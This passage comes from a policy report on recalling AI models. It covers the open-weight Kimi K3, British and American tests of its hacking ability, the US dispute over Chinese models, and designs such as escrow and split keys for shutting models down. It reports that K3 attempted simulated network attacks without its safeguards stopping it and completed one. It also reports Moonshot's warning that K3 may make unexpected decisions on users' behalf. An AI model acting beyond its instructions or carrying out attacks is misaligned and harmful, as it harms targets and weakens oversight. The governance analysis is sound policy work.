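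Moonshot AI concedes that its K3 model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Kimi K3*, published with the weights, reports that K3 scored 43.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 53.3 for Fable 5. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on a benchmark of long programming tasks, but Moonshot says that Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35 per cent of those tasks, which may have lowered its score. Government buyers who look only at the scores could mistake the effect of this safeguard for a lack of ability in Fable 5.

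Moonshot also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous or something small goes wrong. The company advises users who need firm boundaries to write explicit limits into the model's standing instructions. The developer of a hosted model could add these limits for everyone, but each host of K3, such as a ministry, has to read the warning and add them itself.

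### The British and American tests of K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot released the weights. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for itself.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, and it gets credit for intermediate stages such as causing a crash or reading memory it shouldn't. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

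The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) each.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open model | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher than K3 |
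| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was therefore far behind the best closed models, especially in the most dangerous stage of exploit development. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it completed one of them on its own. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone tells it to and gives it initial access to the network.

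The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it included a deliberately planted route through it, so a real company would be harder to attack. Ten attempts, with one success, are too few to estimate the true success rate with much confidence.

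The testers also switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That is the right comparison for someone who has stolen the weights or found a powerful jailbreak. For an ordinary criminal with a paid account, the gap between the closed models and K3 is probably smaller, because a closed model may refuse a request that K3 would attempt.

Average success rates also understate the danger of a model that nobody can take away from an attacker. If K3 succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so a criminal group could probably afford to keep trying. The developer of a closed model might ban the group after its first attempt, but if the group used K3, only the target's own defences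 would be likely to stop it.

The assessment makes no recommendation about whether Moonshot should release the weights, and neither institute had authority over a Chinese company. Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

### How far behind open models are

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

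This estimate predates AISI's tests of K3's published weights, and the joint assessment doesn't express K3's results in months. Closed developers have since advanced to Mythos 5.1 and the GPT-6 generation. The figure is best read as an estimate for the summer of 2026.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability so far in April 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that open models may not match them as quickly. In June the best open model was only a few months behind, but the April jumps fell within that period.

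AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a model can't be recalled after publication, defenders have to use this time to prevent some of the harm that a recall would have prevented. The delay is shorter than the time many organizations take to replace an old computer system.

AISI's results cover only hacking, so they don't measure how far open models trail in other areas, such as biology or the drafting and translation that most ministries would use them for.

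### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

K3 revived an argument in Washington about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Commerce Department officials had drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. After K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training it on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

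The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, lists other options that officials discussed, including a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also considered which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

Nvidia led the opposition, publishing a letter in support of open weights on 24 July with 24 other signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Mistral. The letter, which Microsoft also posted, called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying of closed models instead of sweeping restrictions on techniques that other developers use legitimately. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the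 only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports. In his post for Anthropic, he proposed keeping powerful chips from authoritarian states, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputes that open models will help defenders as much as attackers. He fears that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while even the best defence would take years.

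Both camps have money at stake in what Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". Meinhardt and colleagues report that Nvidia gets roughly $30 billion of its revenue from sovereign AI, and every government that runs its own open model needs chips. Anthropic sells closed models, which K3 undercuts. OpenAI's position was harder to follow. It signed the letter, but the Times reported that it had pushed for restrictions on its Chinese rivals.

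Chinese commentators were hostile to the reported US plans. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who saw the plans as a sign that the United States feared losing its technological lead.

The opponents are right that restrictions would come too late for K3, since no restriction can recall copies people have already downloaded. Amodei has the better argument about future models, because testing before publication is the only check that happens while a developer can still withhold a model. But an American testing law would not bind Moonshot when it publishes from China, so the law would also need Beijing's cooperation.

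After the protests, the administration backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. It may still discourage the use of Chinese models in less direct ways. The Decoder reports that a source told Axios to expect procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on American companies that use them.

This matters to other governments because Woodward and Rogoyski find that open weights are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a "more politically exposed" one. K3's licence shows one way that exposure could arise. Large American clouds need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, so a ban on doing business with Moonshot would cut off any ministry that rented K3 from them. A ministry running K3 on its own machines would keep the model, but might have trouble buying more American chips if Washington disapproved.

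### Whether local copies of closed models would preserve more recall

Part of the case for promoting American exports was that customers who are refused American models may turn to open models, which nobody can recall. The same argument applies to governments that want local copies. A developer that offers them a sealed copy with an expiring licence can no longer recall the model instantly, but can still end its use within weeks. Offering such copies might therefore keep more of the world's AI subject to recall than refusing them would.

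The effect of offering sealed copies depends on what the ministries that take them would otherwise have used. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 ministries want local control. If developers refuse, 40 adopt open models and 60 accept a hosted service. If developers offer sealed copies with the 31-day licence discussed earlier, 20 of the 40 take them, but so do 30 of the 60 that would have accepted hosting.

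| How the ministries run their main model | Developers refuse local copies | Developers offer sealed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with recall in hours | 60 | 30 |
| Sealed local copy, with recall in about a month | 0 | 50 |
| Open-weight, with no recall | 40 | 20 |

The offer raises the number of ministries whose model can be recalled from 60 to 80, but halves the number whose model can be recalled within hours. It also creates 50 sites from which the weights could leak. If each site has an illustrative 1 per cent chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak within three years is about 78 per cent. After a leak, the closed model would be as hard to recall as K3.

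A more basic problem with counting ministries is that Moonshot could not recall K3 once it had published the model, so a criminal can use it whether or not a French ministry does. If developers persuade the ministry to use a sealed closed model instead, K3 remains just as available to the criminal, and a stronger model is now at risk of leaking.

The argument is stronger for faults that mainly hurt a model's own users, such as an agent deleting hospital records, since each ministry that uses a recallable model is better protected. The argument may also hold over a longer period, because government customers help pay for the next open model. Moonshot's licence for cloud companies is presumably meant to earn money from such demand, but nobody has shown that government purchases would affect whether Moonshot publishes its next model.

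Developers would gain more from a concession where their closed models are much more capable than open ones. A ministry may find an open model good enough for translation or routine drafting and have little reason to take a sealed closed one. For defending a power grid against hackers, it may want the best model available and a guarantee that no one will switch it off. Developers have the most to offer in this second case, but a leaked copy of the best model would also do the most damage.

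Cost affects whether a government can run any large model itself, but does little to push it toward an open one, because a sealed copy of a frontier model also needs local hardware. A country that can't afford 64 chips for K3 will probably rent a hosted service. Open models are cheaper to rent. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. A ministry with its own chips would pay for them even when they sat idle, so its cost per task could be much higher.

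Many governments would use open models even if they could get a sealed copy. More than half of the government-backed language models whose origins are public already build on someone else's published model. Their makers wanted support for local languages, lower costs or a model they could adapt, and a sealed copy would not have met all those needs. A sensible government that got a sealed copy would probably also keep an open model as a fallback, so the concession would change which model it uses every day but not end its use of open weights.

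On balance, the argument supports offering local copies of closed models that are about as capable as the best open ones. A leak would then add little to what criminals can already download, and the ministry would get a supported product that the developer can still withdraw. For hacking, that would mean a closed model released roughly four to seven months before the newest open one, by AISI's estimate. A model with dangerous biological skills might have to stay with its developer much longer. A ministry that wants the newest model for cyber defence would still have to choose between a hosted model that Washington can withdraw and a weaker one it can keep.

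## Proposals for guaranteed access and shared control

Several proposals would make it harder for Washington to withdraw a closed model for political reasons. Under some, the American government would make a binding promise not to do so. Others would give someone outside the United States a copy of the weights or a share of the keys. A binding promise would still let the developer recall a dangerous model, but allies would have to believe the promise. Sharing weights or keys would require less trust in Washington, but most of these schemes would also slow down a justified recall.

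### Woodward and Rogoyski's plan

Woodward and Rogoyski published the most complete plan in August 2026. They think almost no country outside the United States and China could realistically train a frontier model. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment guessed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to do it. Woodward and Rogoyski would rather governments secure access to models built by others and prepare for the possibility of losing it.

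The preparation is fairly cheap. Organizations that run critical services would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They would store the fallback's weights on domestic machines with enough chips to run them, because a foreign company can cut off access to an open model it hosts as easily as a developer can close an account. Staff would regularly practise switching over. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the computing would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a team to test models would cost tens of millions a year. Small states could share the cost, as EU members do through EuroHPC, their joint supercomputing programme.

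In practice, using suppliers from different producing countries means using one American and one Chinese supplier. The UAE has promised Washington not to do that, and other partners may have to make the same promise to get chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes deeper pooling through a US-led partnership of allied states and companies, which would train a frontier model and could then transfer it to licensed organizations in member states. A government that part-owned the model might be harder to cut off, but recalling the model would require every licensee's cooperation.

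The rest of Woodward and Rogoyski's plan is diplomatic. Dependent states would negotiate, alone or in groups, for advance consultation, published criteria for restricting access, exemptions for allies, and remedies. Producing states would keep access open for allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure even when they cut off everyone else. Lutnick's exemptions of 26 June did something similar, but only for American organizations.

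A state needs both parts of the plan because the best cyber-defence models are closed. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even Britain, with its supercomputers and testing institutes, can't secure continued access by itself. They don't explain who would decide whether the United States had broken its promise, or what remedy could make up for losing access to a model.

### GPS and Galileo

The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, for tens of billions of dollars in total. The two argue that allies duplicated a working system because assurances from the state in control "are never fully credible". They think AI developers'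 promises are even harder to believe, because a private company also has duties to its shareholders and creditors.

The United States made a stronger promise in 2007, when it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). This promise is easier to believe because breaking it would require new hardware. But Washington could remove this ability without giving up much safety, since nobody expects to have to recall a navigation signal. A developer that removed its ability to stop a model would prevent abuse of that ability, but would also be unable to stop the model in an emergency.

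The comparison with GPS is also weaker because allies are less able to build their own alternative, as Europe did with Galileo. A navigation system lasts for years once it is in orbit, while a frontier model falls behind within months. The US government therefore has less reason to keep its promises of access.

The US government has accepted limits on its own power before. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the US Treasury was collecting European banking messages, allied governments obtained European oversight of each request. Chavez worries about how long such limits last, because a president can cancel a promise made in an executive order in a day, while the laws that let the US cut off an ally stay in force unless Congress repeals them. He wants the limits to start in government-backed export deals and move into law once they have worked. Until then, allies are protected mainly by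 the embarrassment the US would face if it broke its word. American officials have publicly called their promise of chips to the UAE "ironclad", and breaking it without a good reason would do some damage to their reputation with every other buyer.

### Separating a safety recall from a political cut-off

Officials justified the June order on safety grounds, but foreign governments mostly read it as a demonstration of American power, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. A treaty or contract could reduce this confusion by defining in advance what counts as a safety recall.

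Chavez comes closest to drafting the rules. The US government could cut off a trusted partner only on listed grounds, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, a serious security breach or stealing model weights. It would normally cite its legal authority, notify the partner and give it a chance to fix the problem, but a faster procedure would cover narrowly defined emergencies. Officials would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service, and AI systems behind essential public services would keep running even during a full cut-off.

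Nearly all of these grounds concern something the customer has done. A fault in the model falls under a separate rule, which requires the government to justify the breadth of any restriction on a whole model and choose the narrowest form that works. That rule would have ruled out barring every foreign national without an explanation. But the promise to keep essential services running is hard to keep if the fault is in the model a hospital uses, unless the hospital can switch to another.

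Leicht suggests a simpler test, "access parity". A country would host data centers for an American developer, and in return the developer would promise to sell there whatever it sells in the United States. Leicht argues that the Fable 5 shutdown didn't breach parity, because Americans lost the model too. Chatham House recommends a similar trade, in which countries offer specialized capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access.

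Americans and foreigners both lost access, but the order barred only foreigners. If Anthropic had had a working nationality check, it would have kept serving Americans while every ally lost access. A parity clause should therefore apply to what the government orders, regardless of what the developer has to do to comply.

Parity is still a useful test because a fault in a model is present wherever the model runs, so a recall over one should reach American and foreign customers at the same time. A recall over a breach at one site can fairly be limited to that site, but the home state should then have to show evidence of the breach. An agreement that combined Chavez's list with Leicht's test could treat any other withdrawal as political. This combination is an inference from their proposals, and it has a gap because Washington could withdraw a model from every commercial customer while its own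 agencies quietly kept it.

A contract could bind the developer to these terms, but, as Chavez points out, a sanctions order overrides any contract that conflicts with it. Leicht hopes that companies with money at stake abroad would lobby Washington for exemptions. Such lobbying might shorten a cut-off, but Anthropic had many foreign customers in June and the order still lasted 18 days.

Some American procurement standards go much further. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes emerging federal requirements for "irrevocable government use rights" and treats them as an indirect demand for open weights. A foreign ministry with the same clause in its contract and a copy of the weights could lawfully refuse any recall.

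### Weights held in escrow

In an escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow as a way for the United States to make its promises about powerful AI credible. The US would hand over money or other assets and get them back only if it kept its commitments. In one version, many American AI chips would be placed in a jurisdiction where the US has little control, and the US would keep using them remotely. The Gulf data centers already slightly resemble this arrangement, but no agreement allows the UAE to keep the chips if the US breaks its commitments.

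The paper is about American restraint and doesn't propose releasing model weights to host states. If the idea were applied to weights, the developer might deposit an encrypted copy with an institution in a neutral country and the key with a second institution. The two institutions would release the model to the host state if the developer went bankrupt or a political cut-off lasted longer than, say, 30 days. Microsoft's planned Swiss repository follows similar logic for cloud software, but not for weights.

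The deposit could deter Washington from a long cut-off for political reasons even if nobody ever released a copy, because Washington would know that such a cut-off meant it would lose control of the model. For the same reason, it might use its export powers to forbid the deposit.

Someone would also have to decide whether a cut-off was political. If the developer withdrew a model because it could help build a weapon, the host might claim that this was a pretext and demand the copy. If the escrow agent released it by mistake, the recall would fail permanently. The agent would need its own experts, access to secret evidence, and the willingness to refuse a government. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises another problem, that a powerful United States might steal the assets back, and suggests that the holder could destroy them if it noticed the theft. Destroying the deposit would be good for safety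 but would leave the host without the copy.

Even a well-run escrow would help only in a long dispute. If the weights were released after a 30-day wait, the June order would have ended 12 days before the release. A shorter wait would leave less time to establish the facts. The deposit would also be another valuable target for thieves.

### Splitting the keys

Researchers have suggested several ways to make a model depend on more than one party. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes dividing a model's parameters among the parties so that nobody holds a complete copy. This would probably be slow across borders, because the parties' machines would have to exchange data for every answer. Keeping the encrypted model in one place and dividing the key is more practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that lock a model's weights during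 training until an oversight body grants a key. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses chips that start a job only when several parties have signed it.

These proposals mostly concern training or first release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes closer to addressing recall. It argues that nobody should be able to slow chips remotely or revoke their licences without multilateral authorization. Splitting a key among the developer, the home state and the host state would apply the same idea to a model already in service.

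The developer can split a key into three shares so that any two recover it. It chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each party a different point on the line. Any two parties can draw the line and read off the key, but one party alone learns nothing about it because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. In practice, the parties would combine their shares only inside sealed hardware, since otherwise two of them could keep the key and never need the third again.

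The number of shares needed to run the model also determines how many parties must refuse in order to stop it. If all three shares are needed, any one party can stop the model by withholding its share, but if two are enough, two parties must withhold theirs. In general, if k of n shares are needed, n − k + 1 parties must refuse. As with any expiring licence, the refusal takes effect only when the current permission runs out.

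Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for shared control. Permissive action links keep a weapon locked until several authorized people agree to unlock it. Requiring agreement causes few problems there because everyone wants a nuclear weapon to stay unused nearly all the time. If a hospital's model needed similar agreement to run, a missed signature would shut down a system that should run almost constantly.

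*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a small trial of shared control. Anthropic supplied a model, Britain's AI institute supplied secret biology questions, and the non-profit OpenMined ran both inside a secure enclave. Each side could approve or refuse the computations, and the test took under two hours once everything was installed. The trial shows that a company and a government can share control of one evaluation, but it did not test whether shared control can keep a public service running during a dispute.

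### Three votes on a recall

Suppose three hypothetical parties decide independently whether to stop a model. Each wrongly orders a stop in 5 per cent of years and supports a needed stop 80 per cent of the time. If any one of them can stop the model, the chance of a wrongful stop in a given year is 14.3 per cent (1 − 0.95³). A needed stop fails only if all three oppose it, so it succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³).

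If two of the three parties must agree, the chance of a stop is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is each party's chance of ordering one. That gives 0.7 per cent for wrongful stops and 89.6 per cent for needed ones. The wrongful figure is slightly too high, because it counts two mistaken orders in the same year as agreement even if they came months apart.

The last two columns of the table assume instead that the developer always does what its home state does.

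| Who can stop the model | Wrongful stops per year, independent | Needed stops that succeed, independent | Wrongful stops per year, developer follows home state | Needed stops that succeed, developer follows home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home state alone | 5% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.2% | 9.8% | 96% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 89.6% | 5% | 80% |
| All three together | 0.01% | 51.2% | 0.25% | 64% |

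If the three parties are independent, requiring two votes is better than a single switch on both counts. That advantage disappears if the developer follows its home state, as Anthropic did in June, because the home state then controls two of the three votes. If a key were split among an American developer, Washington and Abu Dhabi, for example, Washington could shut off the model without Abu Dhabi's agreement.

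Other links between the parties would have similar effects. All three might rely on the same test report and miss the same fault. A host that depends on American troops may not want to vote against Washington, nor a developer against a host whose money it depends on. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on digital identity in China, describes the independence of parties appointed by a state as "institutional, not mathematical". Giving the developer's vote to an international body or a court in a third country would help more than improving the cryptography.

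### Whether to share the switch

The best reason to share control is that neither a company nor a government should hold the power to shut down a model alone. A developer may leave a dangerous model running to protect its revenue, and a government may stop a safe one to win a trade dispute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research warning that hardware controls would let governments shut down computing they merely found inconvenient. Control can also be reciprocal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two hypothetical institutes that give each other some control over their use of a risky technology, so that both can be careful. A host state with a real vote might also agree to recalls that it would resist if a foreign company imposed them.

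ARCHES adds that shared control is worthless if the parties stop the system too often. If any one of three independent parties could stop the model, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in ten years would be about 79 per cent. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, a proposal on the European Commission's Futurium forum, has this weakness because it would give European regulators a veto over every output of a foreign model. The veto would protect Europe from a bad model, but it would also add another party that could wrongly stop the system.

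Delay is the most serious objection. Three parties can't vote sensibly until they see the evidence, and in a cyber emergency the evidence may be a working attack that the developer is reluctant to share. The host may also refuse because it benefits from the model. If the host supports only 30 per cent of needed stops while the other two still support 80 per cent, the success rate under the two-vote rule falls from 89.6 to 73.6 per cent, which is worse than letting one careful party decide alone.

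Whether stopping the model should take one party or two depends on how much harm the model could do. Compared with requiring two votes, letting any one party stop the model raises the yearly chance of a wrongful stop by about 13.5 percentage points. It also lowers the chance that a recall fails when one is needed by 9.6 points. If the model needs stopping in 2 per cent of years, the one-party rule is better whenever a failed recall does more than about 70 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. That ratio would be well below 70 for a model that wrote bad legal advice and far above 70 for one that could help someone start a pandemic.

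The parties could also set different rules for pausing the model and for keeping it off. Any one of them might pause it for 72 hours, after which it would restart unless a second party agreed to keep it off. The US government could still interrupt a foreign service for three days, but it would need another party's agreement to extend the interruption.

### Returning to an older model

Wrongly stopping a model does much less harm if users immediately get another one. If the replacement is an older closed model, some ability to recall it remains, unlike with the stored open-weight model that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. The design below is this report's own analysis, not part of their plan.

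The host and the developer would first test the older model on the work it might have to take over, and agree that it was safe enough to keep. The developer would then install it in sealed form beside the newest model, with its own key and the longer licence suggested earlier for disconnected sites. When permission for the newest model lapsed, software at the site would unload it and load the older one without waiting for approval. At 10 gigabytes a second, loading a one-terabyte model would take less than two minutes, so the site wouldn't need a second set of chips if it could tolerate a short interruption.

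Software agents built for the newest model might behave differently on the older one, so switching without testing could cause an accident. An old model can also become more dangerous as attackers discover new jailbreaks, and the developer would still need a way to retire it. A stored open model from another developer could be a second fallback if both models had the same fault.

The design protects a host against a political order only if the order does not cover the older model. Lutnick named two models in June, but he could have named all of Anthropic's. An access agreement could limit an emergency order to the version with the fault and require separate evidence against the older model. If Washington ignored the agreement, the host would still have the older model until its licence expired.

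The table shows which of the five powers a developer would keep under each proposal. The entries are inferences made on the assumption that nobody has extracted the weights.

| Proposal | Stop | Change | Monitor | Limit users | Know where copies are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to a hosted model | Yes, on the agreed grounds | Yes, perhaps with notice | Yes, within the agreed terms | Yes, but not by cutting off the protected state | Yes |
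| Stored open weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weight escrow before release | Yes, for the hosted service | Yes, but the deposit also needs updating | Yes, for the hosted service | Yes, within the agreement | Yes, if the escrow agent is honest |
| Weight escrow after release | No, unless the released copy is sealed and licensed | Only if the host agrees | No | By contract only | The released copy only |
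| Keys split three ways, two needed to run | Only with a second party, when the permission expires | Only with a second party | Only if the parties agree to it | Through the approved software | Yes, for sites that have received keys |
| Older closed model on standby | Newest model soon, older one when its longer licence expires | Through new licences | Only if the host agrees | Through the approved software | At delivery, then by inspection |
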